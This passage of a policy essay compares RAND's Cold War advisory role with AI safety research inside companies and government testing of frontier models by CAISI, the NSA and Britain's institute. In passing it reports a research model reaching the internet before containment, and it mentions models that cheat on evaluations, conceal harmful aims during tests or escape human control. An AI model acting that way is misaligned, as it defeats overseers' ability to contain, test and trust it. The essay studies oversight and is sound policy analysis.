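Company researchers can reply that independence is of little use without access to the system. OpenAI's detectors monitor a model's internal activity during training, which requires having the model and controlling the training run. Outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents because the company told them. Anthropic concedes that evaluators understand less about a company's systems than the company does, since it says it wants to close that gap.

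Company researchers also get fast feedback. When a research model reaches the internet, the people who designed its containment learn that the design failed. MIRI's theorists had no such feedback, and the closest parallel at RAND is the bomber basing study. Company researchers are probably better placed than any earlier group in this history to answer the narrow question of whether a safeguard works.

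Safety researchers employed by AI companies are in a weaker position on whether the company should build the model at all. No containment test can answer that question, and their employer has already decided to build it. Anthropic's August report includes a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report. An analyst could in principle conclude that the risks outweigh these benefits. But that conclusion would threaten the company's existence, and it is hard to imagine a company commissioning a study in the hope of reaching it.

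In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin publicly criticized Anthropic for, among other things, dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the reply and agrees that the cost was substantial. Amodei defended dropping the commitment as a matter of flexibility. He also restated his "race to the top" strategy, in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry and has far more influence if its models are among the best.

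Amodei's list is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on safety research against its short-term interest, but it does not test the premise that safety depends on staying at the frontier. If that premise is wrong, each improvement in Anthropic's models adds to the danger its safety staff are trying to reduce, and people who joined because they believed the premise are poorly placed to discover the mistake. RAND's bomber analysts were likewise poorly placed to question the assumption that there would be bombers.

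### A client with a product to sell

An AI company commissions safety research and acts on it, sometimes within half an hour. It pays the researchers, chooses most of the problems they work on, and controls what they may publish. The company is therefore as much a client to these researchers as the Air Force was to RAND.

The closest precedent in RAND's history for safety research inside an AI company is its first two years, when it was part of Douglas Aircraft, which sold planes to the Air Force. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also work inside the seller, and they evaluate its products. If the Air Force had bought a bad bomber, it would have lost its own crews. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who were never the company's customers, so the company has less reason than the Air Force had to want the whole truth about a defect.

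The likely bias is also the opposite of the one in the missile gap, since a company about to release a model benefits when the model's dangers are underestimated. Critics should therefore look for risks that the company has rated too low and for questions about stopping that nobody inside the company has asked. They have less reason to expect the faults of a military sponsor, such as loyalty to one service's weapons or an exaggerated view of a foreign enemy, because an AI company does not plan or fight wars.

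## Government AI institutes and the move to classified testing, 2023–2026

In November 2023 the British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute. Until then, officials who wanted to know what a frontier model could do had to rely mostly on the company that built it. The institutes hired researchers to test models for their governments.

The American institute was part of NIST, the Commerce Department agency that also ran the TrojAI contest. It originated in President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, wanted to reduce the risks from models and to mark AI-generated content so that people could recognize it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

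In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. No law required companies to take part. RAND had studied bombers that its client owned, whereas the institute studied models owned by companies that could withdraw access.

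### Security agencies join the testing

The Defense Department formally joined this work on 20 November 2024, when the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members. The Defense Department's representatives included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories also joined, as did the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

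The taskforce's work included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members were to develop new tests together and run joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute could hardly have covered some of these subjects alone. For example, the Energy Department's laboratories design American nuclear weapons, and a civilian tester without access to their secrets would struggle to judge whether a model's advice could help somebody build one.

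All this happened under Biden, before either government dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Defense and intelligence agencies were already involved, although a civilian body chaired the taskforce and the companies could still refuse to cooperate.

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." Yet the center's tests were now to focus on national-security subjects, namely cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its job also now included arguing against foreign regulation of American technology. In autumn 2026 the center became CAISSI when the administration replaced "AI" with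 "super intelligence", the president's preferred term.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to write an attack will score badly on a hacking test even if it is capable of writing one. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI had also updated their agreements.

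The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters noticed but could not find out why the department had removed it, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

The center was in a weak position to defend its role. In April its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director. The center received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Open Philanthropy's first grant to the think tank CSET averaged more, at $11 million a year. A draft bill would authorize $100 million for the center, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it has almost no chance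 of passing in the current Congress. An attempt to add similar funding to another bill failed on a procedural rule.

Other parts of the government wanted to do the testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. They were worried about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A draft executive order would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to examine new models, but Trump postponed it a few hours before he was due to sign it, CyberScoop reported.

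### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a milder version on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing system. They were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The system works as follows:

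1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly its ability to hack.
2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. A company can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
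5. The company and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The government therefore has a period as the only outsider with access.

The order leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. One sentence mentions the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of results with developers. The next reads, "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA." In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took this to cover the sharing of results (Budd (2026)). A paper from the Federation of American Scientists takes it to cover both the threshold and the designation, which seems the more natural reading. The order also lists the officials the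 director should consult. The Commerce Department, whose center had completed more than 40 evaluations, is not on that list, although it had a consulting role in designing the system as a whole.

The order rules out any mandatory license or preclearance for new models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the label is not voluntary, because the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He has a point about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. The agency still needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The label alone does not oblige a company to do anything under the order.

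But the government has other ways to apply pressure. The week after Trump signed the order, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary program has to consider what the government could do to companies that refuse.

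The tests cover only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or had hidden harmful aims. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, toward AI security, which includes protecting them from cyberattack. But some research serves both. OpenAI had to contain a model that reached the internet in September 2026, and whether such a model can break through a barrier depends largely on how well it can hack.

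### The NSA as tester and user

According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), the White House completed the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. Publishing the classified tests might have made them useless, because companies could have trained their models to pass. That is a weaker reason for withholding the rules about who takes part and what they agree to.

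One rule did become known. In August, the White House told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Early testing matters most for these excluded models, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The NSA can download an open-weight model and test it as soon as it comes out, but by then it is too late to act on the results.

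Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He also connected the approach with a White House directive on adopting AI (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). Three days after the executive order, Trump had told the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA wants AI to help its own analysts search huge collections of data, and its cybersecurity chief expected tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

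The NSA therefore judges how dangerous the models are and is also a likely customer for them. It belongs to the Department of War, a general runs it, and it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA has a reason to get the flaw repaired, but also a reason to keep it secret and use it against a foreign government. Testing a model for 30 days before anyone else has it could serve either purpose. Nothing in the order suggests that the testing is meant for the second, and the order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. But an outsider could not tell from classified results how the agency had balanced the two.

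The NSA's hacking experience also helps it test models, because it can compare a model's performance with real attacks and defenses, much as Air Force officers could compare Paxson's bomber plan with what they knew of flying. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models thoroughly.

VandeHei also reports that over the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly out of fear that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei describes the NSA acting on this information in December,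 when it warned organizations to replace vulnerable encryption and issued guidelines. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. The warning and the companies' statement are public. The account of rejected models has much less support because VandeHei names neither the models nor his sources for it.

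If he is right, the NSA learned of a dangerous result in AI research and tried to stop further work on the subject, including work it had neither paid for nor commissioned. The Air Force seldom did this with RAND's research. The NSA's reason was respectable, since publishing a method for breaking encryption could harm almost everyone who uses the internet. But the arrangement depends heavily on the agency's judgment, because people outside it could not have known in the summer that there was anything to dispute.

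### What the Commerce Department's center still does

The NSA did not replace the Commerce Department's center. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial systems, and gives it six tasks:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry write voluntary standards.
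2. Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead *unclassified* evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.
5. Coordinate with other bodies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, on how to evaluate models, and carry out evaluations.
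6. Represent American interests abroad, by guarding against burdensome foreign regulation and working for American dominance of international standards.

The first two tasks are close to what the original institute did. But the word "unclassified" matters more since the executive order, because the NSA now leads the process that covers the most sensitive hacking tests. Under the second task, the center is also supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus is a sensible use of a small budget, but it suits some dangers better than others. Testers can demonstrate that a model writes a working attack much more easily than they can demonstrate that it has aims it conceals during tests. Still, the center's research blog has covered some problems of this kind, including models that cheat on evaluations.

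The third and fourth tasks call for analysis that an intelligence agency might commission. Officials want to know how far behind the Chinese companies are and whether their products are safe to use. They can use the answers in export rules and diplomacy, but this won't necessarily make any model safer. The sixth task makes the center an advocate, a role that is hard to combine with testing. If its researchers found that an American model was dangerous, they would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it, but the center is also supposed to argue against such restrictions when it considers them unnecessary.

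Its place in the government has also become less certain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since officials are more likely to read a report from their own staff and have more opportunity to change it.

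### Did the center stop publishing?

Several reports in June 2026 that the administration had stopped the center from publishing its evaluations trace back to one article, Amrith Ramkumar's 9 June story in the *Wall Street Journal*. Budd, who asked the White House on 26 June to let the center publish as far as possible, cited it, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes it. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources said that Cairncross and other officials had told the center to pause public reports while the government carried out the executive order. The center could continue testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies.

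Neither Budd nor Gizmodo cites a written instruction, and a White House spokeswoman's comment to the *Journal* did not confirm or deny one. The first-hand evidence therefore comes from people whose names and jobs readers do not know. They may well be right, but the center's own publications are a useful check on their account.

On 17 July, more than five weeks after the *Journal*'s story, the center released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. Its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, about four months before GLM-5.2.

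The comparison rests on a common scale built from many tests. On this scale a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by

10^(*d*/400)

If one model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds of solving one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91 percent. Two models can therefore have similar percentages on an easy test but be far apart on the scale.

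CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also gives scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released only to selected organizations. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind Chrome into working attacks. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
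| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The center tested the American models with some safeguards turned off to measure their maximum capabilities. So in July it published hacking scores for the kind of American model that had alarmed officials in May. Any halt in June must have allowed exceptions or ended within weeks, at least for assessments of Chinese models.

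A narrower restriction fits the evidence better. In August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on the subject, though one of the center's tasks is to look for "malign foreign influence." In November the Associated Press reported without qualification that the center had stopped publishing its research. Late that month, the news section of the center's page still featured the July assessment, as one would expect if nothing important had followed it.

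The assessment of GLM-5.2 looks honest. The center found the model more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, but weaker at coding than Z.ai claimed. Z.ai placed its coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that it could not have seen in training. The center downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not withhold access. Other researchers can do the same and check most of the results, whereas nobody outside the intelligence world could check the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles.

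Accurate reports can still mislead the public if officials choose which ones to publish. If the center tests American and Chinese models with equal care but publishes mainly on the Chinese ones, readers will learn much more about the weaknesses of foreign models than about those of the models most Americans use. One assessment is not enough to show that this is the policy, but the officials who reportedly decide what the center may publish are also responsible for promoting American AI.

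### The British comparison

Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and it has continued to publish. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Persuasion is an awkward subject for CAISI. It is not among the three risks in the center's mission statement, and an administration that accused its predecessor of censorship has reason to avoid research on how AI changes people's opinions. A government institute published Hackenburg and colleagues' result even though it is unflattering to AI companies, because it suggests that a product used by hundreds of millions of people could influence them more effectively than a trained campaigner.

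The British institute has about eight times as much money as the American one, which is a likely reason they now differ. Another is that most frontier companies are American, so a British minister has less to lose from an unwelcome finding about OpenAI than an American official who is counting on the company to stay ahead of China. The institutes' new names do not explain the difference, because the two began within days of each other and changed their names within a few months of each other.

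Still, the persuasion study is weak evidence of how Britain would handle a finding that embarrassed its own security services or a method for breaking encryption. The institutes also share tools, so an American order to stop publishing does not cut researchers off from one another completely. For example, CAISI used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, for some of its work on GLM-5.2.

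### Assessors who depend on the state

In October 2026 a paper by Mingyan Iris Liu proposed an outside check on the classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its errors. It also objects that nobody has published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, and proposes that NIST write them.

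Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centers, a category that includes RAND's Air Force division, to test models. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud computing services. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and defense contracts.

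The candidates have long histories of government work. One belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which published Schelling's paper on total disarmament in 1961. Another is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose testers exposed weaknesses in the best detectors in the TrojAI program. The others are part of MITRE, a non-profit engineering organization, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

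Liu argues that these centers are independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They do not need money from AI companies, so in her view they have no stake in whether a model receives the label. This gives them an advantage over safety staff who own shares in their employer. As long as the government has the model, they also avoid the problem METR faces when a company can revoke its access.

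But the same agreements tie the centers to the Defense Department, and the paper counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the tests as a qualification. Although independent of OpenAI, the centers would depend on the NSA's parent department, whose judgment they were supposed to check. Collbohm could defy the Air Force over Polaris because the Air Force could not easily replace RAND. The Defense Department would have at least four centers to choose from, so it could replace a difficult assessor more easily, unless each center had a long contract or its own subject.

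Dependence on the state can also reduce the technical value of a second opinion. Suppose the NSA's tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and the assessor's tests also miss one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one dangerous model in 100. If the assessor uses the NSA's tests and shares its assumptions, both may miss the same one in ten, and the second check adds almost nothing. RAND's analysts relied on the same secret estimates as their client and so shared its belief in the missile gap.

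The centers could help most by designing their own tests, including some for dangers other than hacking. Their reports would presumably have to stay partly secret, but the assessor could at least have the right to tell Congress when it disagreed with the NSA and whether the agency had changed its decision. METR has a modest version of this right, since it can disclose that Anthropic has redacted METR's findings.

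## The case for treating advanced AI as a national-security project, 2024–2026

Liu's testing centers would work for the Defense Department under contract. Researchers can also serve a military purpose without a contract if they come to see advanced AI mainly as a source of state power.

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If she reports this to the company that built the model, the company has to decide whether to release it. If she reports it to defense officials, they will also want to know whether China has a similar model, how easily China could steal this one, and what the United States would lose by waiting. They will look for different evidence too, since they may learn more from an intelligence report on a Chinese laboratory than from another experiment on an American model. Even though these officials have not paid her,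 a researcher who wants to keep their attention will choose her next project with them in mind.

These officials have commissioned no work, so they are not yet an operational client. But they could easily become one once there is research that answers the questions they would have asked.

Four texts published between June 2024 and March 2025 presented advanced AI as a matter of national security. They came from a former OpenAI safety researcher, a commission that advises Congress, RAND, and a safety researcher writing with two technology executives.

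### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay on the state's role, Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, can be reduced to five premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will decide wars. By the early 2030s it will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete.
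2. China will try to steal it, and no private company can protect it from a determined Chinese effort.
3. A democratic government should control a weapon of such power, and a chief executive should not.
4. Companies that compete for customers may not slow down when safety requires it.
5. Officials will accept all this once AI has frightened them badly enough.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the US government will run some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the government to work with the leading AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalize them, and he expects those companies to merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

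Safety researchers who joined such a project would have a client in every sense that RAND did, but they would be less free than RAND was. Researchers at a guarded site could hardly threaten to close the project the way Collbohm could threaten to close RAND.

The fourth premise explains why someone worried about safety might want AI treated as a national-security project. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with a lead could use some of it to be cautious, for example by delaying a training run for three months, while competing companies would struggle to agree on a delay. But he also imagines officials considering such a delay just as they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. In that case, the officials responsible for safety would also be responsible for winning the race, which would give them a strong reason not to delay.

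His forecast has done fairly well so far. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI proved able to hack critical systems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did alarm officials in the spring of 2026. But the executive order that followed set up voluntary tests and ruled out licensing. The companies have not merged, though there is still time for the rest of his forecast to come true.

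*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses securitization theory to criticize him. In this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when a speaker presents it as a threat to survival and persuades an audience to accept exceptional measures. Aschenbrenner's writing fits this description well. His chapter summaries, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduces, warn that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." The essay also draws on Sears (2023), who studies why great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity as a whole, and finds the same preference for national security in Aschenbrenner.

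But the theory describes how people come to believe in a threat, and that threat may be real. The essay's better objections are that Aschenbrenner never properly considers a pause in development and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. His case for a government project depends on the alternatives being worse, so it is weak if he has left out a serious one. He has also founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which gives him a financial interest in the subject but does not make his premises false.

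### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, issued 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the commission defined as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to help make the project a national priority.

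The recommendation assumes that AGI is achievable soon, that being first matters greatly, that China is trying to be first, and that a crash program is the best way to beat it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the head of the military software company Palantir, defended the second assumption by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. Critics mostly disputed the third, arguing that the commission had very little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

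Talk of a race could help cause one. If Chinese officials believe that the United States has started a crash program, they have good reason to start their own, and American officials can then point to it as proof that they were right. The missile gap shows that such a belief can last for years without evidence.

The sharpest criticism of the proposal came from people who also want to treat AI as a matter of national security. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily find a giant desert laboratory and that missiles could reach it. They add that many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They expect such a project to end in extreme escalation, because China would not wait to find out whether the Americans had succeeded.

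*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of research into how the United States could set up and secure such a project. It describes the leading American AI companies as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that agents of the Chinese Communist Party already have access to them. If this is right, a crash program without much better security would speed up China's work as well as America's.

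### RAND's five problems

RAND's February 2025 paper, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, made more cautious claims. Mitre presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity the next month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He did not claim that this would happen soon, but argued that the government should plan for AGI because it is plausible and its effects could be very large.

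One national-security problem AGI could pose is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back. Another is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI at different speeds. AGI might also help people without expertise make dangerous weapons, or escape human control and act on its own. The competition to build it might also cause a war nobody wanted.

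The second problem Mitre raises undermines the commission's proposal. He cites research on military innovation suggesting that a country's ability to adopt a new technology matters more than being the first to invent it. The last problem he raises resembles the critics' warning about races. He says that governments will react to what they believe their rivals can do, and that a misjudgment could start a preemptive attack or an arms buildup.

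The five problems are also hard to solve together. Mitre presented them again in June 2025, in a series of talks for military planners, and SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) records that progress on one may undermine progress on others. For example, heavy secrecy would help keep AGI away from terrorists but make it harder for China to check that the United States was not building a wonder weapon.

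Mitre offered the list for judging the next National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. It suits that purpose, but it also treats the arrival of AGI as something the Pentagon must prepare for. A researcher who adopts it will ask how the armed forces should respond to a system that escapes control, and is less likely to ask whether a company should be allowed to build one.

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about speculative threats applies less to Mitre than to Aschenbrenner, because Mitre says that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and what it will be like.

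### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. They say the subject requires "thinking about the unthinkable", as Herman Kahn's work on nuclear war did.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on two dangers. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that built it but lost control could destroy them along with itself. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they have reason to stop any such project. Because AI projects are easy to sabotage, each state can expect its rivals to disable any bid for superintelligence before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position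 of the major powers, even without a treaty.

The threats form a ladder:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as damaging a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

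A government would have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that spies could learn enough to tell at most companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model. They recommend putting data centers far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

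The threat is credible only if the projects remain vulnerable. Hypersonic missiles can destroy any data center above ground. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such defenses, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They also oppose trying to secure AI companies against a superpower's spies, which Aschenbrenner wants to do. If he got that security, China could not watch an American project or quietly sabotage it.

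The comparison with nuclear deterrence hides a large difference in the punishment. Let *V* be what a state gains by finishing its project, *C* what it loses if rivals stop it, and *p* the chance that they notice the project and manage to stop it. Compared with not trying, the attempt is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *C*

so rivals can deter it only if *p* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). Suppose, with invented figures, that *V* is 10. In a nuclear war the attacker may lose its cities, so *C* might be 1,000, and a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. A state that loses a training run has lost much less. If *C* is 1, its rivals must succeed more than 91 percent of the time. Spies who notice 90 percent of projects and saboteurs who stop 90 percent of those would succeed only 81 percent of the time, and the state would go ahead.

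Hendrycks and colleagues have two ways to improve these odds. A government that fears losing control of its own AI will value finishing less, which reduces *V*. Rivals can also raise *C* by threatening wider hostilities, but this brings back the danger of war that limited sabotage was meant to avoid.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection. It accepts that the proposal is not itself a call to race, because mutual sabotage would slow both sides, but warns that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

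Observation is probably the weakest part of the plan. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk in its own models. A foreign intelligence service would have the harder task of judging how close a project was to superintelligence from stolen messages and satellite pictures. Secret sabotage can also fail as a warning, because a government that blames its failed training run on a software bug doesn't know it has been warned. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to hide an attack. They recognize this danger in part, since they say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge.

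Nobody has measured *p*, just as nobody in the 1950s had measured an attacker's chance of destroying a bomber base. Green demanded that Kahn explain where his numbers came from, and the same demand applies to the claim that sabotage is easy.

### The reply that states will act anyway

Defenders of this approach say governments will intervene whether or not AI researchers help them. Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, uncertain only about when the government will act and how competently. He thinks officials who start early will have time to improve security and prepare a workable organization instead of improvising during a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that trying to keep governments out cannot change AI's military importance. On this view, a safety researcher who refuses to advise the state leaves its decisions to people who know less about the risks.

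RAND's basing study supports the reply. The Air Force was going to build overseas bases with or without Wohlstetter, and his team's advice made its bombers safer. The events of 2026 also support it. The NSA began testing models, and the administration asked companies to pause work that might break encryption. Officials needed technical advice for both, and if it had come only from the companies, officials would have depended on the businesses they were checking.

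But Aschenbrenner and the commission need to show more than that governments will get involved. A government can also intervene by licensing models, testing them or negotiating limits with its rivals. Good advice doesn't require a race either, and an adviser who treats one as certain may make the other choices less likely.

### RAND's work on AI and who pays for it

RAND is both the historical precedent in this comparison and now one of the main institutions advising officials on AI. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its researchers have run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners respond to a disruption caused by advanced AI. Andrew Marshall thought war games had been RAND's most useful method.

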